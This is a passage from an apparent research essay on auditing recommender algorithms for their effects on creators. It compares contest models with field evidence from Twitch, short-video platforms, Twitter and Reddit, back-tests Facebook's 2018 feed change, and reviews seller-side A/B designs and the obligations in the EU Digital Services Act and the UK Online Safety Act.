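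The two percentages also give a rough estimate of the cost exponent ρ, which was assumed in the earlier models. If the 12.5% refers to the number of people watching at any moment, and a streamer's gain is proportional to viewers multiplied by hours, a small streamer keeps streaming until the cost of another hour equals the gain from it. If cost is proportional to hours to the power ρ, a 12.5% fall in viewers reduces hours by 20.4% when ρ is about 1.6, close to the 1.5 that Yao and colleagues assumed in their simulations. I wouldn't rely on the match, since streaming less may itself drive viewers away and the averages hide large differences between streamers.

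After Ninja left, streamers who already spent at least a quarter of their time on other games cut their output by about 7%, compared with 28% for those who focused on Fortnite. The most popular third of streamers hardly changed their output, while the middle third cut theirs by nearly 40%. A contest with a single audience could not represent the difference between Fortnite-focused streamers and those who also played other games. An exposure game could, but only if the auditor removed some Fortnite fans from the user population when Ninja left.

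### Which creators cut back?

*The Power of Star Creators* (2026) also studies departures from Twitch, but it compares the affected units with unaffected ones weighted to match their trend before the departures. It confirms the main result. After a star left, streaming and viewing in the star's category fell considerably and stayed lower for several months.

Its findings about streamer size appear to conflict with those of Foerderer and colleagues. Major streamers reduced their output and micro streamers did not, although both lost viewers. The conflict may come from how the studies group streamers, since some in Foerderer and colleagues' middle third could count as major in this study. Small streamers may also keep streaming because they do it for fun and never earned much from their viewers. Streamers under contract with Twitch largely kept up their output, while those without a contract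 cut back significantly. A contract may provide income that depends less on the audience, or it may oblige them to stream.

A suspension provides a different test because the star disappears without moving to a competitor. *When Stars Are Silenced* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2025) studies the temporary suspension of star creators on a large Chinese social media platform. The remaining top creators saw little or no change, middle-tier creators lost engagement, and the smallest creators gained exposure. A contest model with a fixed audience would predict the smallest creators' gain. The middle-tier loss looks more like what happened on Twitch, perhaps because these creators had depended most on viewers who came for the stars.

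To predict the effect of losing a star, an auditor therefore needs to know where the star's viewers can go and what else they watch, as well as the star's share of exposure.

### When the platform chooses the prize

A platform also directly affects the size of the prize by deciding how to split each feed between creators and advertisers. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* models this choice. A viewer loses c for each unit of attention, whether it goes to a video or an ad. A viewer gains v × q from a video of quality q in a favourite category, and nothing from other videos or ads. Quality is the creator's ability times effort, and creators exert effort because they value exposure. The platform earns a fixed amount for each unit of attention spent on ads.

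If the platform knows everyone's type, it shows each viewer as many ads as they will accept without leaving, which is more when the content is better. It also demands so much quality in return for exposure that each creator barely gains by taking part.

For example, suppose there are two equally large groups of viewers, each interested in one category. Let v = 1, c = 0.5 and every creator's ability be 1. A creator's effort equals the number of viewers reached, counting each group as 1. The table gives averages per viewer.

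| Each video is shown to | Quality | Attention to videos | Attention to ads | Total attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the interested group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The whole interested group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both groups | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Halving creators' exposure within their own category cuts total attention by three-quarters, because fewer people watch and each has less reason to stay. In the last row, half of the videos in every feed are worthless to the viewer, but the platform shows twice as many ads as in the second row because the extra exposure has doubled the quality of the other half.

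In the full model, abilities and valuations vary. The platform gives no exposure to creators below a minimum ability, and shows those just above it only to the most interested viewers in their own category. As ability rises, the platform adds the rest of the category and then viewers outside it. Exposure jumps at the minimum ability because a creator with a tiny audience would make content too poor to be worth showing. In a Tullock contest at r = 1, by contrast, a creator's share shrinks smoothly to zero as ability falls.

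The price of ads has no effect on the best allocation in this basic version, since it multiplies the profit from every allocation equally. It does matter if the platform can also pay creators directly. When ads earn more, the platform motivates creators with more money and less exposure, and shows viewers fewer videos from categories they don't care about. An auditor who calibrated a model when ads were cheap could therefore have the wrong share rule after prices rise, even if creators and viewers have not changed.

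The model explains why the prize isn't fixed, but it couldn't forecast the effect of Ninja's departure, because it has only one platform and so many creators that no single one matters. It also sets no limit on a viewer's attention, so one creator can gain viewers without another losing them. The Tullock contest is at the opposite extreme, since a creator there can gain viewers only by taking them from others.

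### Adding the audience's response to an audit

An audit needs to estimate how total attention responds to the content on offer, and a single elasticity is unlikely to be enough. In Shen and colleagues' test at Snap, offering viewers far fewer creators reduced viewing across the whole feed by only about 1%. A fixed audience may therefore be a reasonable approximation for a change that affects ordinary creators, but the Twitch studies show that it can fail badly for a star.

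To reproduce what happened on Twitch, where the remaining channels lost viewers after the star left, the model has to include people who come for the star and then watch others. The most obvious repairs would not do this. If the auditor adds a constant to the denominator of the share rule, to represent people who close the app, some viewers go when the star leaves, but each remaining hour of streaming still attracts more viewers than before. The same happens if total attention falls with total output, but less than proportionally.

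The assumption of a fixed audience matters for any algorithm that moves exposure away from stars. Under it, the audit counts everything the star loses as a gain for other creators. It ignores the possibility that the star will move to a competing platform and take viewers who also watched those creators.

An auditor could use past departures and suspensions to estimate how much of the audience a star would take. Even an imprecise estimate may be useful. In the example with two rivals, an estimated loss of 10% to 30% means the rivals will produce more, because the whole range is below the 36% threshold. If the range is 20% to 50%, the auditor can't tell whether they will produce more or less.

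## How far real competitors follow the equilibrium

The Twitch departures show what happens when a model's assumptions about the audience are wrong. An equilibrium model also assumes that each creator finds the best reply to all the others, which may not hold. That is hard to check on a live platform, where nobody knows what an extra video costs its creator. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the cost and the prize, so it is easy to calculate what players should do and compare it with what they do.

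### Too much effort in the laboratory

Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, ran a typical experiment of this kind. Students competed in groups of four for a prize of 80 tokens, worth £2. Each chose an effort between 0 and 80 and paid for it whether or not they won. After each of the 30 rounds, the computer showed the result and reshuffled the groups. At r = 1 and a cost of one token per unit of effort, the Tullock formula gives an equilibrium effort of 3 × 80/16, or 15. At that effort, the group spends 60 tokens in total and each player gains 5 on average.

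*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that real players' average effort in 30 experiments at r = 1 was 72% above the equilibrium. (The abstract of an earlier survey, Sheremeta's *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, gives 72% as the median.) In one experiment, almost 80% of participants exceeded the equilibrium. With three players, a 72% excess turns the average profit into a loss, because together they spend 115% of the prize instead of the equilibrium 67%.

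Players' efforts also vary far more than in the model, where identical players all make the same effort. In practice, efforts cover the whole permitted range, and the same person's choice varies a lot from round to round.

Sheremeta lists several explanations. Some people enjoy winning for its own sake. In one experiment, some participants paid to win a contest with no prize, and these participants also spent more than the others when there was money at stake. Other people make mistakes, care about doing better than their rivals, or decide on impulse. The difference matters for creators because they should make fewer mistakes with practice but will probably still enjoy winning.

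Effort fell with practice in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, but it levelled off after the first 15 rounds, still above the equilibrium. Chowdhury and Marini's (2023) reanalysis of the same 30 experiments, also titled *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found that the excess was about 45 percentage points higher when people played only once. The excess also grew by about 21 points with each additional player. That rate of increase can't hold on a platform, since with a hundred creators it would put effort at more than twenty times the equilibrium.

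The theory is much better at predicting whether effort will rise or fall. According to Sheremeta, experiments confirm that total effort rises with the size of the prize and does not fall as more players join, that weaker players reduce their effort when they face stronger ones, and that effort falls when luck matters more. Much of the audit depends on the last of these predictions, which is about decisiveness.

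*Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) found a similar mixture in a contest with two stages of bidding. Average total bids were about the same in every version of the game, as the theory predicts. But about 10% of total bids exceeded the value of the prize, which should never happen in equilibrium, and more players than expected bid nothing.

### Sharing a prize instead of drawing lots

Most of these experiments give the whole prize to one player by lottery, whereas creators usually get a share of exposure. Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. In half of their sessions, the players divided the prize in proportion to effort. Separately, in half of the sessions, the cost of effort was effort²/30 instead of effort, so each further unit cost more than the last. They chose the numbers so that the equilibrium effort was 15 in all four combinations.

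With rising costs, players in the lottery overshot the equilibrium by roughly three times as much as players who shared the prize. Average effort differed by more than 11 tokens between the two groups, which implies averages of very roughly 32 in the lottery and 21 with sharing. With constant costs, sharing had no significant effect on average effort. Under both kinds of cost, sharing made players more alike and each player more consistent.

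Most creators face both shared exposure and rising costs, so the excess among them may be closer to 40% than to 72%. The version with both features was also the only one in which participants did not lose money on average.

Excess effort may not cancel out when an auditor compares two algorithms. If creators always worked 40% harder than the model predicts, the predicted percentage change between algorithms would still be right. But in the experiment, replacing the lottery with sharing reduced effort by about a third when costs were rising, even though the equilibrium stayed the same. A platform would make a similar change if it replaced occasional huge hits with a steadier audience of the same average size, and an equilibrium model in which creators care only about average exposure would predict no response.

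### Copying the winner

Creators choose what to make as well as how much effort to put into it. In a ranking competition, participants write documents for a search query, see how a search engine ranks them, and revise their text for the next round. This is closer to a creator's situation because participants decide what to write and may not know how the ranking works.

*CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for such competitions, reports that students in the earliest controlled competitions imitated the documents that had ranked highest. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) calls this "mimicking the winner" and notes that it also occurs when people compete alongside AI agents and when AI agents compete only with each other. In each case, the less successful authors tend to copy, and the documents become more alike.

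Almost any theory, including equilibrium theory, would have predicted the similarity. With a single query, the exposure game has in effect a single user, and every creator does best by matching that user exactly, whatever the temperature. Creators who copy the winner therefore end up producing the same content as creators who calculate their best reply.

When there are several audiences, copying successful creators can lead to a different outcome from the equilibrium. In the earlier example with four creators and two equal groups of users, at τ = 0.25, two creators settle near each group in equilibrium. Suppose instead that one creator has an early success with the first group and the other three copy it. Each then gets 25% of the exposure. Any of them could nearly double that, to 48%, by switching to the neglected group, but a creator who only copies winners will never discover this. The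 audit would then forecast two kinds of content on a platform that ends up with only one.

Copying is a reasonable strategy for someone who doesn't know the ranking rule, because a high rank is the best available evidence of what the rule rewards. AI tools may give creators better evidence. *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025) entered language models in competitions against students without disclosing the ranking function, and its best methods did well. *RLRF* (2025) trains models on the ranker's own feedback, and these models beat ones given only instructions and examples.

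A creator with such a tool could come close to the best reply without understanding the algorithm. Equilibrium forecasts may therefore become more accurate as these tools spread, although so far AI agents have copied winners much as students do. The competitions also provide little evidence about clickbait because, as Reinman and colleagues explain, this line of research concentrates on changes that don't make a document worse.

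### Nearly four times the exposure, 6% more videos

The most direct test of predictions about how much creators produce comes from a large Asian short-video platform. In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed an experiment on 960,401 creators with fewer than a thousand followers each. For two weeks in March 2022, the platform gave a higher ranking to videos from a random half of these creators. That half got 265.65% more exposure and uploaded 5.87% more videos than the other half.

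The quality of the videos did not seem to fall. Viewers who watched for more than a minimum time were about as likely as before to like the videos or comment on them, and slightly more likely to share them. The boosted creators also replied to comments more often, though perhaps only because they had more comments to answer.

The model in which creators choose how much to make gives a specific prediction for this experiment. Suppose a small creator makes x videos at a cost of c·x^ρ and gets total exposure E, with each unit of exposure worth v.

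1. The creator has only a tiny part of any user's attention, so making 1% more videos brings in about 1% more exposure, worth 0.01·v·E.
2. Making 1% more videos raises the cost by ρ%, or 0.01·ρ·c·x^ρ.
3. The creator stops where the two are equal, so x^ρ = vE/(ρc).

Output is therefore proportional to exposure raised to the power 1/ρ. The boost multiplied exposure by 3.66. At ρ = 1.5, the value Yao and colleagues assumed, output should have risen by a factor of 3.66^(2/3), or 2.37, an increase of 137%.

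The observed increase corresponds to an elasticity of 0.04, compared with 0.67 in the model. The model would match this only if ρ were about 23. Making 10% more videos would then cost about nine times as much, which is implausible for someone filming on a phone. So the model must be wrong about something besides the cost of production.

The prediction concerns each creator's best response. The boosted videos received less than 1% of the platform's traffic, so rivals had little to react to. The prediction's failure therefore has nothing to do with which equilibrium the creators reached.

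### Is the comparison fair?

In the model, every unit of exposure is worth the same to a creator. This platform shares revenue with creators according to how much people watch, but the median creator in the experiment had two followers and probably earned next to nothing. The reward for such creators is attention, and the hundredth view may be worth much less to them than the first.

The model can also allow for diminishing returns to exposure. If exposure E is worth E^a to the creator, output varies as exposure to the power a/ρ. With ρ at 1.5, the experiment implies that a is about 0.07, so doubling a creator's exposure would raise its value to them by only about 5%. The experiment can't distinguish steeply rising costs from quickly diminishing returns to exposure, because both produce the same small response.

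Another reason for caution is that creators had little time to respond. Someone who posts once in two weeks can't see a video do well and respond with another in that time. The platform also doesn't appear to have announced the boost, so creators could only infer it from how their videos performed, and they had no reason to expect it to last. The average would be the same if the creators of about 4% of the videos had responded exactly as the model predicts and the other creators had not responded at all.

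Only 182,753 of the 960,401 creators uploaded anything during the experiment, but this inactivity does not explain why the 5.87% difference is so small. Creators who post nothing with or without a boost lower both groups' averages in the same proportion, so they leave the percentage unchanged.

A bigger problem is that the average doesn't show which creators received the extra exposure. The most popular 1% or so of these small creators accounted for 79% of views but only 18% of uploads. If they also got most of the boost, exposure for the others rose by much less than 266%, and the others' elasticity was higher than 0.04. The popular group still responded weakly. The regression results imply that they uploaded about 3% more, compared with about 6% for the rest.

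### Likes on Twitter, and going viral on Reddit

The Twitter experiment gives a similar result. Mummalaneni and colleagues report that when the platform multiplied some users' scores by 16 for two weeks, those users received an average of 724 likes, replies and reposts, against 269 for the others. Over the next two weeks, the boosted users wrote 1.7% more tweets than the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

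The average is even more misleading here, because the median user received eight such reactions in both groups. So the boost mostly benefited accounts that already had large audiences, and many users had nothing new to respond to. After allowing for differences between users, Mummalaneni and colleagues estimated that the average user writes about one more tweet for every 24 extra reactions. The effect is several times smaller for the median user.

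The researchers counted tweets after the boost had ended, when a fully informed user would have had no reason to write more. The increase therefore measures how far past success affects people's habits or expectations, not how they would respond to a permanent change in the algorithm.

*Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) cites a third experiment, on Facebook, in which 10% more feedback led to 0.7% more posts. The table compares all three experiments with the model.

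| | What increased | Change in output | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-video platform | Exposure, 3.7 times | +5.9% | 0.04 |
| Twitter | Likes, replies and reposts, 2.7 times | +1.7% | 0.02 |
| Facebook | Feedback, 1.1 times | +0.7% | 0.07 |
| Volume model, ρ = 1.5 | Exposure | | 0.67 |

Srinivasan found that output rises far more after a post goes viral, by 183% on Reddit and 190% on TikTok. On Reddit, "viral" means only that a post was in the top fifth by attention. At an elasticity of 0.04, an increase of 183% would require about 18 billion times as much exposure, so the elasticity clearly isn't the same everywhere.

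Part of the gap may come from the method. Posts didn't go viral at random, and whatever made one succeed may also have made its author more eager to post. Srinivasan reports that people whose posts went viral had previously behaved much like those whose posts didn't, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The rest could be a real difference between the effects of a first success and further success. On Reddit, the first 20 upvotes raised output substantially, and the next 200 added little by comparison. Srinivasan also ran an experiment in which bots added AI-written comments to randomly chosen posts. Users who received three comments posted 15% more over the following week. Six comments had no effect on average, partly because other users more often disliked the comments or accused the commenters of being bots.

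These results suggest that creators care a lot about having some audience and much less about its size. A model that values every view equally will overstate the response of creators who already have viewers and could understate the response of people who have none.

### Fewer stars, more uploads

A recommender also affects output in ways other than exposure. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, report an eight-day experiment in January 2021 on a video platform that doesn't pay for uploads. The platform randomly chose 15% of its most popular creators and stopped recommending their videos to a tenth of its users. The typical creator in these users' feeds had about a quarter fewer followers than the typical creator in the control group's feeds.

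Users in the treatment group watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more than those in the control group. Their videos got no more likes, comments or shares, and they gained no more followers. An exposure game or a Tullock contest would have predicted no change in their output, because the reward for making a video was the same as before.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations, which their experiment can't separate. People who watch less have more time to make videos, and people who see fewer stars may think they have a better chance of success. The second would resemble the discouragement seen in the laboratory, except that here the competition only looked weaker.

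The effect is sizable compared with those in the other experiments. At the elasticity from the short-video experiment, a platform would have to give creators over 80% more exposure to get 2.71% more videos. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different users. But an algorithm that recommends fewer stars may raise output as much by changing what creators watch as by giving them more views, and the audit counts only the effect of the views.

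### What creators can see

All these creators knew much less than the audit assumes. On Twitter, authors could not see how often the platform showed their posts or whether it was boosting them. They saw only the reactions, which depend as much on the quality of a post as on the algorithm. An author whose likes doubled could reasonably have concluded that their last few tweets were unusually good.

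In the ranking competitions with an undisclosed rule, participants could see how the documents were ranked but not why. Creators can thus observe the share rule's results only for existing content, but choosing a best reply requires knowing its results for content that nobody has made.

Lack of information doesn't explain everything, though. In the short-video experiment, boosted creators gained almost four times as many new followers as the others, in line with their extra exposure. That would be hard for a creator to miss, although about half of the additional followers went to the most popular 1% or so. Many of the creators who noticed must have been content to post as often as before.

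The streamers on Twitch had better information, since they could watch their audience shrink while they were on air. Their response was far stronger, with a ρ of about 1.6. They also differed in other ways. Many earned money from streaming, and the loss of viewers lasted for months. An auditor using the volume model should therefore estimate its response separately for professionals and occasional posters.

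### Direction and size

The evidence supports the models' predictions about whether output rises or falls when an algorithm changes a creator's own exposure. Output rose in all three platform experiments, and the main predictions about prizes, rivals and luck hold up in the laboratory. The predicted direction becomes unreliable when the change also affects something the model leaves out. Removing stars from the feed raised output when the models predicted no change, and losing a star from Twitch lowered output when a contest model with a fixed audience predicted an increase. For topics, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that creators move towards what already ranks well, which may not be where the equilibrium is.

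The predicted sizes are much less reliable, and errors in them can reverse the advice. In the earlier example with two creators of relevance 1 and 0, sharpening the match from 1/τ = 0 to 1/τ = 2 cuts output by 44% if ρ is 1.5, but by only about 4% if ρ is 23. With ρ at 23, a platform that gave up matching altogether would gain about 4% more content, while user satisfaction would fall from 0.88 to 0.50. Hardly any platform would accept that trade, so there is almost no case left for exploration as a way to keep established creators productive.

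Giving small creators more exposure also directly reduces viewing time. In a second experiment on the short-video platform, removing half of small creators' videos from the candidate pool raised total viewing time by 0.33%, although the most active viewers watched slightly less.

The case for showing newcomers to a few people is stronger, because the first viewers seem to matter most. Srinivasan's model of a platform supports doing so if creators' interest in attention fades quickly enough as they get more of it. The platform should then show users some poor content, because the promise of an audience attracts creators who will also make good content. A higher τ is a clumsy way to give newcomers an audience, since it spreads exposure among all creators, including those who already have plenty. None of these experiments measured how many new creators the promise of an audience would attract,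 and two weeks would have been too short to find out.

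## Using the audit before a launch: access, checking and legal duties

Platforms ran most of the experiments on creators' output and hold most of what a realistic audit requires. Working with a platform also brings restrictions. Yao and colleagues, for example, withheld the details of their Instagram evidence under a non-disclosure agreement. In a 2023 summary of the exposure game, Hron and colleagues call greater transparency an important step towards independent audits.

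### What an auditor needs, and who has it

| Input | Who holds it | What an outsider could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| User embeddings and traffic | The platform | Embeddings fitted to public ratings or to data that users donate |
| Share rule, including τ | The platform | Published code, or rankings collected with test accounts |
| Payment terms | The platform, which usually publishes its standard terms | The published terms, without private contracts |
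| Creators' costs and responses | Creators, and partly the platform | Surveys and published experiments |

Costs are the hardest to obtain because nobody has them all. Creators know roughly what a video costs them, and platforms can see how output varies with feedback. Chen and colleagues plot how likely Kwai's creators are to post again against the engagement they received. But keen creators may both attract more comments and post more, so such a curve can overstate how much comments encourage posting. The platform would need an experiment to isolate that effect.

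Published code provides only some of the information an audit needs. X has released much of its ranking code, which shows how the system combines its predictions but not what its users like.

An outsider can still run the model on many plausible audiences, temperatures and costs, and report only the conclusions that hold for all of them. In the earlier example with 70% of users in one group, a creator gains by abandoning the compromise for the larger group only when τ is below about 0.09. An outsider who knew only that τ was between 0.2 and 1 could rule that move out.

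Outsiders also need advance notice of a change. Facebook announced its 2018 feed change on January 11, and *Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) dates its start to January 29. Outsiders therefore had 18 days' notice, but the point values behind the change became public only in 2021.

### A check that could fail

Neither Hron and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues ran a back-test, which would apply the audit to an algorithm change that has already happened.

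1. Choose a change whose date and contents are known, and collect only data from before it.
2. Run the old posts through the new share rule, and record how much exposure each kind of post should gain or lose before anyone adapts.
3. Compute the equilibrium. Record the predicted changes in topic, tone and volume, with a range for each and a statement of what would count as failure.
4. Record the forecasts of some simpler rules, such as "nothing changes", "existing trends continue" and "everyone copies last month's most successful posts".
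5. Compare all the forecasts with the later data.

Recording the exposure forecast separately from the forecast of creators' responses helps the auditor locate an error. If the exposure of old posts didn't change as predicted, the auditor has the share rule wrong. If exposure changed as predicted but creators didn't respond as forecast, the model of creators is wrong.

One success would prove little. An auditor who guessed the direction of ten changes by tossing a coin would get at least eight right 5.5% of the time. An auditor who already knows what happened can also adjust the assumed costs until the model fits. A platform could easily avoid this problem by filing a dated prediction before each launch.

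Facebook's later treatment of news could be used to back-test two forecasts of how much publishers post. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news posts with reactions to posts by shops, sports leagues and streaming services, which a change aimed at news should not affect. Suppose a publisher with a small part of each user's feed lost half its exposure. At ρ = 1.5, the volume model predicts 37% fewer posts, while the elasticity of 0.04 from the short-video experiment implies about 3% fewer. An auditor could rule out at least one of these forecasts by counting the publisher's public posts. But the auditor would need Facebook's exposure figures, because reactions also depend on what the publisher chose to post.

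### Facebook's 2018 feed change as a test case

The 2018 change is a natural candidate because Hron and colleagues open their paper with it. Facebook made the change under public pressure over Russian interference in the 2016 American election, according to *Facebook Friends?* (2018), a Shorenstein Center report. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found another motive in internal documents, a decline in comments, likes and reshares.

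The new goal was "meaningful social interactions". Facebook gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare, with multipliers for how the people involved were connected. Suppose a recipe gets 1,000 likes and 20 significant comments, while an attack on a politician gets 300 likes and 200 significant comments. If every response counts equally, the recipe leads by 1,020 to 500. Under the point system, before multipliers, the attack leads by 6,300 to 1,600.

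These points measured how well Facebook met its goal, but they were not the complete share rule. To run the exposure game on this change, an auditor would need one set of embeddings that predicts the old ranking score and another that predicts the new one. Embeddings that predict only what people like would miss the posts they argue about.

Researchers inside Facebook concluded that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told the researchers that they had learnt to attack their opponents because attacks got the most engagement.

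Public data support only part of this account. Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted a Washington Post investigation that included an analysis of Polish parties' official pages by Dominik Batorski, founder of a social media analytics firm. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared. But Civic Platform had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. The internal report could still be right, since it didn't name the party and much of the political fighting took place on unofficial pages. But these differences show that a back-test would be weak if it relied on one party's estimate of its own behaviour.

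The evidence on publishers' traffic is also mixed. Hagey and Horwitz cite figures from the data firm Comscore showing that BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 and Breitbart's by 46%. Chiou and Tucker compared the visitors that Facebook and Twitter sent to 136 news sites and found no measurable effect of the January change. They estimated a fall of about 4%, but the standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from a 19% fall to a 14% rise, so a typical loss as large as BuzzFeed's is still possible. They found a larger drop of 14%, significant only at the 10% level, after Facebook began demoting "engagement bait" (posts that beg for likes, votes or shares) in December 2017.

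Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, conclude that Facebook's 2018 change may have doubled how often people shared posts by local Republican parties in America relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although Democrats posted more. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* dates the shift in sharing to late 2018, many months after the launch, and reports that the researchers found its cause difficult to establish. The finding is also about how posts spread, so it doesn't show that either party changed what it wrote.

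Later data give little sign that outrage became the standard formula for news. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, studied 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries between January 2020 and April 2024. About 12.6% of the posts were negative, and they drew less engagement than the rest. The data start two years after the change, so publishers could have turned negative and then turned back before 2020.

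A proper back-test would need every post from before and after the change, including deleted ones, a record of how often each post was shown, and a log of all other changes to the ranking. The log is needed because Facebook also changed the feed in December 2017 and April 2018. That leaves only February and March to observe the January change by itself, and creators would hardly have adapted by then. To tell whether publishers changed what they produced or only what they chose to post on Facebook, the auditor could compare their Facebook posts with what they published on their own websites.

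Predicting only the direction of the response would be too easy a test, because anyone who knew that a comment could be worth 30 likes would expect more posts designed to start arguments. A harder test would be to predict how much the share of negative posts would rise, and for which publishers.

A later change might be easier to study. The 2018 system also boosted posts that it predicted would draw comments or reshares further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health content only, so creators covering other topics could serve as a comparison group. But the pandemic changed health and political content at the same time. Facebook also lowered the weight of an angry reaction from five points to zero by October 2020. A year later, the head of social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party had noticed little effect, perhaps because angry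 posts still attracted valuable comments.

### What other methods can see

| Method | When it gives results | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium audit | Before launch | All creators adapting, but only in a model | Whatever the model leaves out |
| Creator test with simulated full-launch rankings | During a small test | Real creators' exposure and early responses | Rivals' adaptation |
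| Separate groups of creators and users | During a larger test | Real creators adapting to each other | The full-size market |
| Simulated creators | Before launch | Many possible paths, including mistakes | Whether real creators would do the same |
| Staged rollout | After a partial launch | Real adaptation in one region or topic | Effects that cross the boundary |
| Outside audit | After launch | The content users actually receive | What would have happened otherwise |

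The small creator test solves one of the problems with ordinary A/B tests. Ha-Thuc, Dutta and colleagues developed it for Facebook Marketplace in 2020, in *A Counterfactual Framework for Seller-Side A/B Testing on Marketplaces*. For each buyer, the system ranks all items twice, once with the old algorithm and once with the new one. Items from a random 1% of sellers take their positions from the new ranking, and items from another 1% take theirs from the old one. Each test seller's items therefore appear where they would if the same algorithm ranked everyone's items. Items from the two groups rarely compete for the same position, because both groups appear in a buyer's top ten less than 1% of the time.

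Ha-Thuc and colleagues tested a boost for new sellers who had recently received no messages. It raised the share of sellers who received at least one message a day by about 2.5%, both during the test and after Facebook gave the boost to the other 98% of sellers. They call the later comparison a back-test, but it only shows whether the boost had the same effect before and after launch, not whether a model can forecast what sellers will do.

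With groups of only 1%, small platforms can't detect modest effects. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021) presents a version from LinkedIn that allows larger groups but causes more clashes over positions. Wang and Ba (2023), in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems*, show that settling these clashes by an equal random draw can bias the result. If 5% of creators get the new algorithm and 95% get the old one, items from the smaller group will often lose the top positions they should have had. Wang and Ba propose rules that give the smaller group priority more often.

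Feedback is another source of bias. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) studies rankings that depend on a seller's past sales or a video's past exposure. The two groups in an experiment on such rankings can affect each other over time, because the sales or exposure that one group gains change the records the system later uses to rank both groups.

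Ha-Thuc and colleagues measured a causal effect on the messages sellers received, so Hron and colleagues' claim that modern A/B tests have to avoid causal claims about creators is too strong for exposure. But Ha-Thuc and colleagues' design places each item among the content that exists today. If a new algorithm rewards anger, the first 1% of creators to exploit it will compete with mostly calm posts, whereas after launch they will compete with everyone else's angry ones. It may be most useful to measure creators' individual responses in a small test, then use the audit to estimate what happens once their rivals respond too.

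Separate groups of creators and users would show this competition directly, but the groups have to be large. Shen and colleagues analyse a case in which a few items suit a user far better than the rest. A group with a fraction p of all creators then keeps p^(1/α) of the engagement, where a lower α means that exceptional matches matter more. Fitting this formula to their 12.3% loss of viewing time on new and little-seen posts gives an α of about 15. To keep the loss below 5%, each of the two groups would need about 47% of all creators, so one test would take up nearly the whole platform. Under this formula, the loss would not shrink as the platform grew.

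Simulated creators can learn by trial and error or copy successful rivals, so a simulation doesn't have to assume that they find the best reply. Language models can also write posts, which people can judge more easily than points in an embedding space. But these models need careful back-testing, because recent training text probably includes accounts of Facebook's 2018 change, and a model could "predict" the rise of outrage by repeating them. Researchers could reduce this risk by removing names and dates, or by testing the model on changes that never became public.

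A staged rollout by region lets a platform observe how real creators adapt while most users still have the old algorithm. It works best when creators and their audiences mostly share a language or country, because a creator with viewers everywhere has little reason to adapt to a change in one region. A platform with only a few separate regions will also find it hard to distinguish the algorithm's effect from that of local events such as an election. If the forecast was wrong, users in the first region are harmed.

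### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring such an audit. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks at least once a year and before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and foreseeable harm to elections, civic discourse, media pluralism, public health and children. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems affect these risks and how people might manipulate the service.

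Article 34 does not mention creators' incentives, but if a new ranking rule leads political parties to post more attacks, that affects civic discourse. After Facebook's experience, a platform would struggle to call the effect unforeseeable. The duty would probably not cover an algorithm that made cooking videos more alike or led hobbyists to post less.

Platforms decide whether a change is critical, but the European Commission can challenge them. In April 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok for failing to assess the risks of a programme before launching it in France and Spain. The programme gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw it from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August. In January 2026 the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender, including a planned switch to one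 based on the AI model Grok. That case is closer to what a creator audit would examine, although the Commission did not frame it around creators' incentives.

Article 37 requires the same platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors can demand internal data, so they could ask whether a platform considered how creators would respond to a change. However, their job is to check whether the platform complied with the law, often after the launch.

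Researchers have a separate route under Article 40, which lets a national regulator approve them to receive internal data for studying systemic risks in the EU. Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 give examples of what they may request, including data on recommendations and the results of tests on new features. Such data could provide the exposure figures for a back-test. However, a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would reveal trade secrets or create security problems, and researchers would struggle to request data on a launch they don't know about. Article 40 also covers access to public data, and the Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was partly for obstructing that access.

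The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services of all sizes. Before making a significant change to a service's design or operation, the provider must reassess the risk that users will encounter illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, it must also reassess the risk of content harmful to them. Both assessments must consider algorithms. A code from Ofcom, the regulator, also recommends that services with certain risks collect safety data when they test recommender changes on users. None of these duties mentions creators' incentives, and legal content that is dull, misleading or divisive mostly falls outside the assessments for adults.

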